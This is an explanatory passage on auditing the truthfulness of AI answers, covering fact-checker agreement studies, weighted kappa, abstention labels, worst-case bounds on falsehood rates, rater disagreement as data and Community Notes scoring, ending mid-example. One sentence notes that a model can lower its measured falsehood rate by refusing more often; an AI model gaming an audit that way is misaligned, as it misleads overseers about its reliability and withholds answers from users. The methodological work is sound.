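Markowitz and colleagues also report almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Their evidence is that only one of 64 statements PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True" appeared word for word in the *Post*'s database. But the database also lacked 22.6% of the statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse. A statement may be missing only because the *Post* never checked it, or because it recorded slightly different words. Better evidence comes from a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks. Snopes had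 also checked eight of these claims, and FactCheck.org had checked 21. Neither contradicted PolitiFact on whether a claim was true.

The highest agreement comes from campaign advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012 that at least two of three leading fact-checkers had examined. Agreement was between 95% and 100% for every combination of fact-checkers. The communication scholar Michelle Amazeen, who studied advertisements from both campaigns, told Poynter that she treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same because the fact-checkers' scales did not match consistently.

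### Why similar material gave different answers

The studies disagree mainly because they count different things as agreement.

| Comparison | Claims compared | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertisements | 150 | Both find a claim accurate, or both find it inaccurate to any degree | 95% to 100% |
| Lim | 77 | Same level out of five | 64% |
| Lee and colleagues, original ratings | 749 | Same rating | 69.6% |
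| Lee and colleagues, after reading each pair | 749 | No contradiction that the researchers could not explain | 99.9% |

Measures of agreement also depend on which claims are checked. Fact-checkers mostly check claims that already seem doubtful, and only 11% of PolitiFact's articles in Lee and colleagues' data ended in "True" or "Mostly True". If two fact-checkers each find 95% of the claims in advertisements inaccurate, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Actual agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only 0.47, the figure reported for Lim's five levels. The high percentages for advertisements are therefore compatible with the low kappa for candidates' statements.

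Politicians also choose their words more carefully than the people who start online rumours. Lim suggests that politicians' deliberate ambiguity causes some of the disagreement, and a collection of rumours would contain less of this ambiguity.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking. According to The Washington Stand, all three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.38. Mismatched claims and different scales cannot explain this disagreement, so at least some of it comes from the fact-checkers themselves.

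An audit of an AI model resembles this last design, because its raters all judge the same claims on the same scale. But most statements by a good model are plainly true, and raters would probably agree on these more often than on articles that software has marked as suspicious.

### Giving credit for near agreement

Ordinary kappa treats "true" against "half true" as no better than "true" against "false". *Weighted kappa* counts small differences less:

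κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of claims that the first rater puts at level i and the second at level j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the first rater's share for level i times the second rater's share for level j. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how much that combination counts as disagreement. With *linear weights* on a scale of k levels,

wᵢⱼ = |i − j| / (k − 1)

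On a three-level scale, identical ratings have a weight of 0, neighbouring ones 0.5 and opposite ones 1. If every difference had a weight of 1, the formula would give ordinary kappa.

Suppose that two raters judge 100 claims.

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: half true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Rater A: half true | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: false | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
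| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They choose the same level for 60 claims. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 0.35.

The other 40 pairs of ratings are all neighbours, so the weighted disagreement is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. By chance, 42% of pairs would be neighbours and 20% opposites, for an expected disagreement of 0.5 × 0.42 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.41. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.41, or 0.51.

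*Quadratic weights* square the linear ones, so a disagreement between neighbouring grades counts a quarter as much as one between opposite grades. With these weights, the same table gives a weighted kappa of 0.67. An auditor could make the raters appear to agree more by changing the weights, so the weights should be chosen before rating begins.

### When merging levels helps

Merging levels is a cruder way of ignoring small differences. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what language models do when a user disputes their answer. Two experts independently labelled 100 replies by whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. They agreed on 69%, with an ordinary kappa of 0.54. Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised kappa to 0.67.

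The labels describe whether a model keeps its claim, not whether the claim is true, but the reason for the increase applies to truth scales too. Much of the experts' disagreement was about how far the model had revised its claim. Merging the labels left only the disagreements about whether the model had kept the claim at all.

Merging helps much less if raters disagree across the line between the new groups. In the example with 100 claims, an auditor can merge "half true" with either "true" or "false". The raters agree on 80 claims either way, but kappa is 0.60 if "half true" joins "false" and 0.38 if it joins "true". The reported falsehood rate is 50% when "half true" counts as false and 20% when it counts as true, whichever rater's labels the auditor uses. High agreement after merging does not show which grouping gives the more useful falsehood rate, so it is not a reason to prefer one.

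Merging levels also discards information permanently if the auditor publishes only the merged labels. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement and keeps all the levels.

### Journalists grade AI news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC rated AI answers on a severity scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", were based on real searches. The journalists who rated the answers did not know which assistant had written them.

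In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. On each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". The EBU and BBC defined the levels by their effect on the reader. For accuracy, an answer had "some issues" if its errors were minor and would not materially mislead readers, and "significant issues" if its errors could materially mislead them.

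The headline figure was 45%, the share of answers with at least one significant issue. Counting "some issues" as well would raise it to 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy, including direct quotations (20%), and context (14%).

The published counts can also be used to compare the assistants. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from answers to the general question about factual accuracy.

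| Assistant | Significant accuracy issues | Any accuracy issues | Significant issues on any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 51.5% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18.4% | 45.3% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 16.3% | 45.7% | 30% |
| Gemini | 13.9% | 50.1% | 76% |

Gemini had the fewest significant accuracy issues but the second-highest share of answers with any accuracy issue. It was by far the worst assistant on the combined measure, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing issues. A single grade for each answer would have hidden the difference between Gemini's accuracy and its sourcing.

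The EBU and BBC gave the journalists written and video instructions with examples of each level. Project teams then checked whether every "significant" rating had clear evidence and the right classification. These checks would catch overly harsh ratings more easily than serious problems rated as minor. The methodology section includes no kappa or other measure of agreement, and it doesn't describe a test in which two journalists independently rated the same answers. Without such a test, readers cannot tell how much of the difference between 45% and 81% depends on how individual journalists judged what would "materially mislead" a reader. The raters also worked for broadcasters whose material the assistants use, which is another reason to want an independent second rating.

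The BBC had run a similar study earlier in 2025. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The tested versions, including GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the 45% figure as evidence of the problem.

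### The return of the cut-off

An auditor may want to certify that a model's falsehood rate is below some limit, such as 2%. Critics can object that a graded scale does not help with this, because the auditor still has to decide which levels count as false, and that decision turns each grade back into a true-or-false verdict.

Suppose that raters judge 1,000 claims and label 940 true, 30 mostly true, 15 half true, 5 mostly false and 10 false.

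| Levels that count as false | Falsehood rate | Below the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| False | 1.0% | Yes |
| Mostly false or worse | 1.5% | Yes |
| Half true or worse | 3.0% | No |
| Anything less than true | 6.0% | No |

An average score does not solve the problem, because the auditor would have to justify a weight for each level and still set a limit for the average.

The objection is right that a certificate requires a cut-off, but a graded scale lets the auditor publish one cut-off and apply it to all the ratings. In a forced choice, even one with a tie-break rule, each rater decides privately how wrong a claim must be to count as "false". Graded ratings also let readers recalculate the rate with a cut-off that suits their own purposes.

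Reporting results at several cut-offs can also show whether a ranking of models depends on the cut-off chosen. In the EBU and BBC data, ChatGPT had the highest share of answers with accuracy issues, both when only significant issues counted and when minor ones were included, although in the second case its share was barely above Gemini's. Gemini did better than Copilot on significant issues but worse when minor ones were included, so the order of those two depends on the cut-off.

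These advantages depend on raters using the levels in the same way. If one rater's "half true" is another's "mostly false", a cut-off between those levels will treat the same claim differently depending on who rated it. Lim's results suggest that such disagreement is most likely in the middle of the scale, where the auditor may well want to put the cut-off. An auditor should therefore report agreement at the chosen cut-off as well as for the whole scale. In the example with 100 claims, weighted kappa is 0.51 for the whole scale, but kappa is only 0.38 when "false" alone counts as a falsehood.

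## Labels for claims that get no verdict

Each level of a graded scale describes how true a claim is, so no level fits a claim whose truth the evidence leaves open. If a model writes that a mayor privately regretted building a bridge, and nobody recorded the mayor's views, a rater has no more basis for "half true" than for "true". Abstention categories let raters classify such claims without giving a verdict. But raters withhold verdicts for several reasons, and what the auditor should do next depends on the reason.

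### Four reasons to withhold a verdict

| Label | Claims it fits | Example | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | Factual claims that the available evidence does not settle | "The mayor privately regretted building the bridge" | Search further |
| Conflicting evidence | Contested claims | "Eating an egg every day raises the risk of heart disease" | Find out how experts divide |
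| Too vague | Vague and underspecified claims | "Most countries tax sugary drinks", when 105 of 195 do | Ask readers what they take it to mean |
| Not capable of being true or false | Opinions, advice and other statements that assert no fact | "The government should be more transparent" | Leave it out of the falsehood rate |

Partly true claims fit none of these labels. Raters usually have enough evidence to judge the claim about the stroke pill. The sources agree and the wording is clear, so withholding a verdict would hide what the raters know.

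Some test sets use one label for several or all of the four reasons. In *Peerify*, a test set of claims that peer reviewers made about AI research papers, "Not Determined" covers claims that depend on work the paper does not discuss, claims too vague to verify, and claims the paper does not address. When raters checked 800 claims against the papers, 359 ended up with this label. A wider literature search might settle many of the claims that depend on other work but would not settle the vague ones, and the total does not show how many claims are of each kind.

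Raters agree more easily on a catch-all label, because they can agree that a claim deserves no verdict without agreeing on the reason. But an auditor who uses separate labels can combine the counts later, whereas splitting a single count means rating the claims again.

Whether a claim is labelled "Not enough information" also depends on what the rater has read. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that the label describes a claim together with a set of evidence, not the claim alone. In *Peerify*, when raters judged the same 800 claims using the online discussion between reviewers and authors instead of the papers, they marked only 84 "Not Determined". The two tasks differed somewhat, since the discussion mainly shows whether the authors accepted a criticism. Still, a count of undecided claims is hard to interpret unless the auditor also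 publishes what the raters read.

### A rater's abstention and a model's refusal

A rater abstains when they cannot reach a verdict on a claim, but a model that refuses to answer makes no claim about the subject for the rater to judge. Audits can still give both cases the same label. Niwa and colleagues told raters to choose "Unevaluable" for a model's statements about its own limits, such as "I cannot provide detailed information about specific incidents or individuals." Their count of unevaluable claims therefore mixes refusals with opinions and vague statements. Auditors should count refusals separately, partly because a model can lower its falsehood rate by refusing more often.

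Advice on when a model should abstain can also be wrong for raters. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs models that disagreement between sources is no reason to abstain if the sources support an answer that describes the conflict. A model asked whether eggs raise the risk of heart disease can reply that studies disagree, but a rater judging the claim that they do cannot rewrite it, so "conflicting evidence" is a reasonable label. The instructions also distinguish disagreement among researchers from conflicts in which one source is out of date, and only the first kind makes a claim contested.

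### AVeriTeC and "Claim Too Vague"

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a test set of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. It has two labels besides "supported" and "refuted".

| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 26.8% |
| Refuted | 58.4% |
| Not enough evidence | 8.3% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 6.5% |

The last label covers both contested claims and accurate claims that mislead. One example in the guidelines is "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Nobody disputes that claim, so the 6.5% does not measure contested claims alone.

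Each claim went through several raters:

1. The first rater extracted the claim from a fact-checking article and added any missing context.
2. A second rater wrote questions about the claim, answered them from web pages and gave a verdict.
3. A third rater saw only the claim with these questions and answers, and gave another verdict.
4. If the two verdicts differed, new raters repeated steps 2 and 3. If the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

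About 27% of the published claims needed the second round. In that round's final check, raters could also use the label "Claim Too Vague" for claims that were readable but too unclear in meaning to judge. The example in the guidelines is "Ohio is the best state", where it is unclear what "best" refers to. The published data contain only the four main labels, so they seem to exclude claims that raters found too vague.

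The researchers had already removed opinions and predictions, and the first rater could replace a vague claim with the more specific one that the fact-checker had investigated. Under the guidelines, for example, the rater could narrow a claim that Amazon is hurting places across the US to one that those places are losing state tax revenue because of the company. These steps make for a cleaner test of automatic fact-checkers, but in an audit they would remove many of the statements that users read, and 15% would underestimate the share of claims without a verdict.

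Raters also need a rule for claims that lack any supporting evidence. Many fact-checkers call these false, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked for the label "not enough evidence" unless the claim was very unlikely. "Shakira is Canadian" counts as refuted, because so much information about her is available that a link to Canada would have turned up. The claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence gets "not enough evidence", because an earlier one might never have been documented online.

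A second group of raters repeated the work on 100 claims. Kappa was 0.62 assuming that chance would pick all four labels equally often, which corresponds to the two groups choosing the same label on about 71% of claims. Kappa was 0.50 when chance agreement was based on the labels' actual frequencies.

### The undecided claims in JSFactCheckBench

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set by Niwa and colleagues, is closer to an audit because its 1,913 claims come from AI answers. Raters also recorded how each claim related to the user's question.

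| | Answers the question | Adds related information | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 |
| Not enough information | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 |
| Unevaluable | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 |
| All | 483 | 1,250 | 180 | 1,913 |

Raters lacked enough information to judge claims that directly answered a question (29%) about as often as claims that gave related information (28%). *MiniVer-V* (2026), a test set for checking short videos, has a similar share of "insufficient" labels, 59 out of 195 (30%).

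Raters chose "not enough information" for details such as the exact minute of someone's birth. They used "unevaluable" for judgments of size or amount with no stated standard, hypotheticals, value judgments, and the model's remarks about itself. One hypothetical in the guidelines is "If such an incident really did occur, the truth will come to light."

Both counts depend on the rule for merging raters' votes, under which one verdict backed by evidence overrides two votes for "NotEnoughInfo". The table compares this rule with a majority vote, assuming that raters work independently.

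| Situation | Chance of a verdict if one rater is enough | Chance of a verdict under a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One page settles the claim, and each rater has a 60% chance of finding it | 94% | 65% |
| No page settles the claim, but each rater has a 5% chance of misreading one as decisive | 14% | Under 1% |

The rule therefore suits an audit in which raters often overlook pages and seldom misread them.

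A claim was labelled "Unevaluable" only if all three raters voted for that label. If each rater independently had an 80% chance of recognising an unevaluable claim, only 51% of such claims would get the label. When the vote was not unanimous, the researchers ignored the "Unevaluable" votes, so a claim with two of them and one "NotEnoughInfo" vote was labelled "NotEnoughInfo". Some of the 559 undecided claims may therefore be statements that most raters thought nobody could check.

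### Worst-case bounds

Even if an auditor cannot settle the undecided claims, they can only raise the falsehood rate so far. Suppose that raters find T claims true and F false, and leave U undecided. The rate is lowest if every undecided claim is true and highest if every one is false:

lowest rate = F / (T + F + U)

highest rate = (F + U) / (T + F + U)

These are *worst-case bounds*. For JSFactCheckBench, T is 929, F is 250 and U is 559. The calculation excludes the 175 unevaluable claims because they cannot be false, which leaves 1,738. The lowest rate is 250 / 1,738, or 14%, and the highest is (250 + 559) / 1,738, or 47%.

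Any single figure within this range depends on an assumption about the undecided claims.

| Assumption about the 559 undecided claims | Falsehood rate among the 1,738 |
|---|---|
| All are true | 14% |
| They are false as often as the decided claims | 21% |
| Half are false | 30% |
| All are false | 47% |

Dropping the undecided claims also gives 21%, which is a fair estimate for all 1,738 only if undecided claims are false about as often as the others. They may well be false more often, since details invented by a model won't appear on government or news sites, but many true details are too obscure to appear there either. The 13% rate is below the lowest possible rate for claims that can be true or false, because its total of 1,913 includes the unevaluable claims.

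The gap between the bounds equals the undecided share of the evaluable claims, here 32 percentage points. Counting only claims that directly answer a question leaves the gap about as wide, with bounds of 15% and 46%. Rating more claims of the same kind does not narrow it either, because the undecided share stays the same.

With bounds this wide, we cannot tell whether a model is fairly accurate or wrong almost half the time, and we may not be able to rank two models. Suppose raters judge 2% of one model's claims false and 5% of another's, and leave 1% of each model's claims undecided. The first model's error rate is then between 2% and 3% and the second's is between 5% and 6%, so the first is better however the undecided claims turn out. If 10% are undecided, the ranges are 2% to 12% and 5% to 15%, and either model could be better. The ranking is certain only if the gap between the two false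 shares is larger than the undecided share of the model with fewer claims judged false.

The auditor can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the undecided claims more thoroughly. Suppose specialists examine 100 of the 559 and find 60 true and 30 false, with 10 still unsettled. Between 30% and 40% of the sample is then false. Extending these proportions to all 559 gives an overall falsehood rate of 24% to 27%, or roughly 21% to 30% with sampling error included. The sample therefore narrows the range from 32 percentage points to about nine.

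The calculation also assumes that the "true" and "false" verdicts are correct. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) describes bounds that allow for raters' errors, an approach it traces to Horowitz and Manski (1995). To use these bounds, the auditor needs evidence from outside the audit that the raters reach some minimum accuracy.

### Rare labels and frequent doubt in VeriTrail

Worst-case bounds would be narrow if raters rarely abstained, but abstentions may be rare only because of how the researchers defined the labels. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VERITRAIL*, had raters check 560 claims from AI answers against news articles. Besides "supported" and "refuted", the raters could choose "insufficient evidence", "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution" or "I don't understand the claim". The last two labels each made up 1.6% of all ratings.

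Metropolitansky and Larson, however, counted "insufficient evidence" as a verdict. They merged it with "refuted" into "Not Fully Supported", the final label for 26% of the claims. This suits their purpose of checking whether an AI answer stays within its sources. But a claim can go beyond those sources and still be true, so the 26% doesn't measure how many claims were false.

Raters could also mark any label as uncertain, and the researchers promised not to penalise them for it. At least one rater did so for 44% of the claims. Each claim had five raters, so at least 9% of all ratings were marked uncertain, far more than received either rare label. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 on the claims that nobody had marked and 0.38 on the rest. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements, they found some mistakes and some reasonable differences in how raters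 had read the claim or the evidence.

The uncertainty mark therefore identified claims likely to divide raters, while still leaving the auditor with a verdict on each. It did not record why a rater was unsure. The rater might have doubted what the claim meant or whether the evidence was strong enough. Raters could give such reasons in an optional comment column.

### Where raters draw the line

Raters differ in how readily they abstain. In *Peerify*, two models checked claims against the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the more cautious, often choosing "Not Determined" where GPT-5-mini gave a definite label. The models agreed on 57% of the 800 claims. A person settled the other 341, siding with GPT-5-mini on 168 and with Claude on 137, and choosing a different label for most of the rest. Neither model was right often enough for an auditor to treat its threshold for abstaining as correct.

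The choice of rater can therefore change the worst-case bounds. Suppose two raters each check 1,000 claims from the same model. Both find 20 false claims, but one leaves 50 undecided and the other leaves 150. The highest possible rate of false claims is 7% with the first rater and 17% with the second.

People also have trouble with this boundary. In an early account of their AmbiFC data, Glockner and colleagues counted 31,144 disagreements between a verdict and "neutral", the label for passages that do not settle a claim. They counted only 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted". When four raters checked 50 of Liu and colleagues' sentence pairs, agreement (kappa) was 0.44 for "neutral", compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the labels that correspond to "true" and "false". This may be because "neutral" borders on both other labels, whereas a rater has to misread a text badly to confuse "true" with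 "false".

Guidelines draw the line in different places too.

| Case | One set of guidelines | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| A claim denies that something happened, and the sources do not mention it | Niwa and colleagues: "Supported" | Schlichtkrull and colleagues: "not enough evidence" if the event could have gone unrecorded |
| A claim is true on one reading and false on another | Metropolitansky and Larson: "conflicting evidence" | Schlichtkrull and colleagues: "Claim Too Vague", if the dispute continues |
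| The sources omit a fact that almost everyone knows | Metropolitansky and Larson: "insufficient evidence" | Schlichtkrull and colleagues: the rater may use common knowledge |

*Verifying the Verifiers* classifies some test items as ambiguous because the verdict depends on knowledge missing from the document, such as that H₂O is water, and others because it depends on how the rater rounds a number. An auditor can prevent many disagreements over such items by adding a sentence to the instructions, but shares of undecided claims are not comparable between audits with different instructions.

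### Too many abstentions, and too few

Raters sometimes abstain by mistake when they have enough evidence for a verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested an AI fact-checker on 293 claims from existing test sets, including AVeriTeC. In one condition, they limited the search to small collections built around the correct passages, so the evidence was easy to find. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite verdict, even though it had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them.

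The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33 claims. It gave a verdict on the other 18, but automatic checks changed it to "not enough information". One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted this, but then gave the verdict "supported". The checking program found no passage to support that verdict, so it changed it to "not enough information". This prevented a wrong verdict, but it recorded the model's error as a lack of evidence.

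These figures come from one small model, with nine billion parameters, so stronger raters may abstain wrongly less often. But when Pavlíček and colleagues gave fixed sets of evidence to ten models from eight families, the checks again overturned both abstentions and verdicts.

AI raters can make the opposite mistake and give verdicts that the evidence does not support. Qiu and colleagues trained a small language model on examples in which "not enough information" always came with a placeholder instead of real evidence. The model learned to recognise the placeholder perfectly, but when given 54 claims with relevant but inconclusive evidence, it recognised none of them as undecided. Niwa and colleagues saw a similar bias in LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model. The label "Supported" was correct for 53% of the claims they tested. The model gave that label to 54% of claims when it saw each claim with the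 relevant passage, but to 93% when it also saw the user's question and the full answer.

An abstention category is still worth having because it keeps invented claims that nobody can check from being labeled true. If raters have a clear rule for using it, it can also help to specify the rating task fully, so that the labels show which options raters found reasonable. To detect overuse and underuse, the auditor can mix in claims with known answers, some paired with a page that settles the claim and others with pages that only discuss the same topic. The share of abstentions in the first group measures overuse, and the share of verdicts in the second measures underuse.

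## Treating the spread of ratings as data

Even when raters can abstain, auditors usually merge their labels into one. A claim that three of five raters called false then looks the same as one that all five called false. Auditors can instead keep every rating and treat the spread as a result.

### Perspectivism

Researchers who build datasets for machine learning often take a majority vote of their raters and assume the result is correct. *Perspectivism* is the opposing view that differing ratings can each be valid and that merging them discards information. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argues that this view applies to medicine as well as to matters of taste. It cites a study of ovarian cancer slides in which specialists' agreement had a kappa of only 0.25.

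Under *weak* perspectivism, researchers collect many ratings of each item but may still combine them into one label. This includes having experts meet to discuss their views and agree on one position. Under *strong* perspectivism, researchers keep all the ratings when they train or test a model. An audit that takes a majority vote of three raters is therefore close to weak perspectivism, though Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters when there are two labels. If 12 raters chose labels by flipping coins, they would split 10–2 or more unevenly less than 4% of the time.

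The simplest way to train on every rating is to copy the item once per rating. If six raters call a claim true and four call it false, the training data contains ten copies of the claim, six labeled true and four labeled false. Basile and colleagues present this method as strong in their text but list it as weak in their summary table, so the line between weak and strong is not sharp.

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right. She counts only plausible differences as variation, not slips of attention. She accepts that a question such as "What is the capital of Italy?" has a single correct label, but not that "Is this comment toxic?" does. She also objects that many researchers train models on varied labels but test them against the majority label alone. Such a test cannot show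 whether a model has learned that 45% of raters disagreed with the majority.

### Building and scoring a soft label

Suppose 100 raters judge the claim "The new bus line has shortened the trip to work for most commuters". If 60 choose "true", 30 "false" and 10 "not enough information", the soft label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The 60% share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With five raters, the share could only have been a multiple of 20%.

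An auditor might want an AI judge that predicts these shares. A common measure of its error is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of raters who chose option i, and qᵢ is the share the judge predicted. The divergence is zero if the prediction is exactly right.

| | True | False | Not enough information | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
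| Judge A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Judge B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

For Judge A, the sum is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.040. Both judges assign the highest probability to "true", so both would be counted as correct against the majority verdict. Judge B's divergence is about nine times as large, mainly because it gave 5% to an option that 30% of raters chose.

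Some researchers instead use *cross-entropy*, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. It ranks the two judges in the same order, at 0.94 and 1.26, but even a perfect prediction would score 0.90 on this claim. A judge that gave 50% to the right label of a claim on which all raters agreed would get a better, lower score of 0.69. The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this problem but becomes infinite if the judge gives zero to an option that any rater chose. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* stays finite because it compares both sets of shares with their average.

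### ChaosNLI

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 ratings for each of 4,645 items to find out what happens to disagreement when the number of raters is very large. About two-thirds of the items in the collection, ChaosNLI, were sentence pairs on which only three of five earlier raters had agreed. For the rest, raters chose which of two events better explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

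Nie and colleagues could not treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness, so they tested raters on separate items that had a near-unanimous answer. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test for the sentence pairs. Similar items appeared throughout the work, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

The most popular label changed for 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% of those from the other. One pair described a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five earlier raters thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters thought the description left this open. Other splits persisted, such as a 50–50 division among the new raters over whether a person gliding with a huge parachute was "falling to safety".

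A second crowd of 100 rated a sample of the items and produced nearly the same spread. For the sentence pairs, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the crowds was 0.06 to 0.07, about the distance between a 50–50 split and a 58–42 split. Two random samples of 100 people would often differ by almost that much by chance alone. The spread is therefore a stable property of the item, at least for this kind of rater and these instructions.

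The language models of 2020 predicted the spread of ratings badly. On one set of sentence pairs, none predicted the share of raters choosing each label better than a baseline that gave every label equal probability. The models also matched the majority label about 90% of the time when raters largely agreed, but only about 50% of the time when they were most divided. Many of these misses may not be mistakes, since a model that misses a 51–49 majority has chosen the same label as almost half the raters. Those models are obsolete, but researchers still use the data. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), for example, uses it in work on aligning large language models when labels are ambiguous.

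### The 2025 shared task

In a *shared task*, research teams compete on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third edition of one called Learning with Disagreements. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets:

| Judgment | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a reply is | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
| Whether a reply on social media is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 2 to 21 |
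| How close two questions are in meaning | 500 | 4 |
| What one sentence implies about another (from VariErr NLI) | 500 | 1 to 6 listed, from a pool of 4 |

Teams could predict the soft label for each item, the label that each rater would give, or both. The organisers stopped using cross-entropy because earlier research had shown that it can behave counterintuitively. Instead, they used measures based on the plain differences between the predicted and actual shares of raters choosing each label, and on graded scales they penalised a near miss less than a distant one.

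A system called Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks. Its developers trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then showed it examples of each rater's earlier labels. The top three systems all predicted individual raters' labels first, then added them up to get a soft label.

For irony, Opt-ICL's predicted shares were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for a baseline that predicted the same split every time. Part of this error is unavoidable because each reply had only about five raters. If 30% of all readers would call a reply ironic, the share among five random readers will differ from 30% by 17 points on average.

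Predicting individual raters' labels was also hard for irony, where 506 people had supplied ratings. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the labels wrong, only slightly better than always guessing the most common label, which got 31.6% wrong. On VariErr NLI, which had only four raters, the best system had an error of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. That system also used the raters' written explanations, so familiarity with the raters may not account for the whole gain. Every rater in the final test also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether a system could predict the judgments of someone new.

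### Offensiveness, tone and fact

None of the four datasets includes judgments of whether a statement about the world is true. Perspectivism is strongest on questions about how people respond to words. If 30% of readers find a comment offensive, that figure is a complete answer to how many it offends, and nobody has to decide which readers are right. Questions about sarcasm and tone are similar, although a speaker can also be wrong about how a remark will sound.

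The spread of ratings is harder to interpret when the claim is factual. If 30% of raters believe the Eiffel Tower is 320 metres tall, it is still 330 metres tall. The spread describes what the raters believe, and it is evidence about the tower's height only if they had some way of knowing it.

A truthfulness audit includes some questions about how people use and understand words, and others about facts. Whether "most" can describe 105 of 195 countries depends on how people use the word, so the spread of ordinary readers' answers directly measures that usage. Their answers also directly measure how many would take "This pill halves the risk of a stroke" to promise a large benefit. For a contested claim such as the one about eggs, the spread of experts' ratings can show that the field is divided, but not which side is right.

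### How Community Notes finds agreement across viewpoints

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a spread of ratings to respond to factual disputes. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if the ratings meet certain conditions.

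The programme began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. It also allowed a large group of like-minded users to approve a misleading note because it fitted their beliefs. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced the rule with a model that predicts how user u will rate note n:

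r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

- r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating, on a scale where "helpful" is 1 and "not helpful" is 0.
- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this rater.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- iₙ is the helpfulness of the note that leniency and viewpoint do not explain.

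The software chooses the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. It infers viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, so raters do not have to declare their politics. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the core rule is to publish a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks.

Suppose that 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.2 for each of them. If we ignore the small effect of the penalties on notes A and B, the model gives these values:

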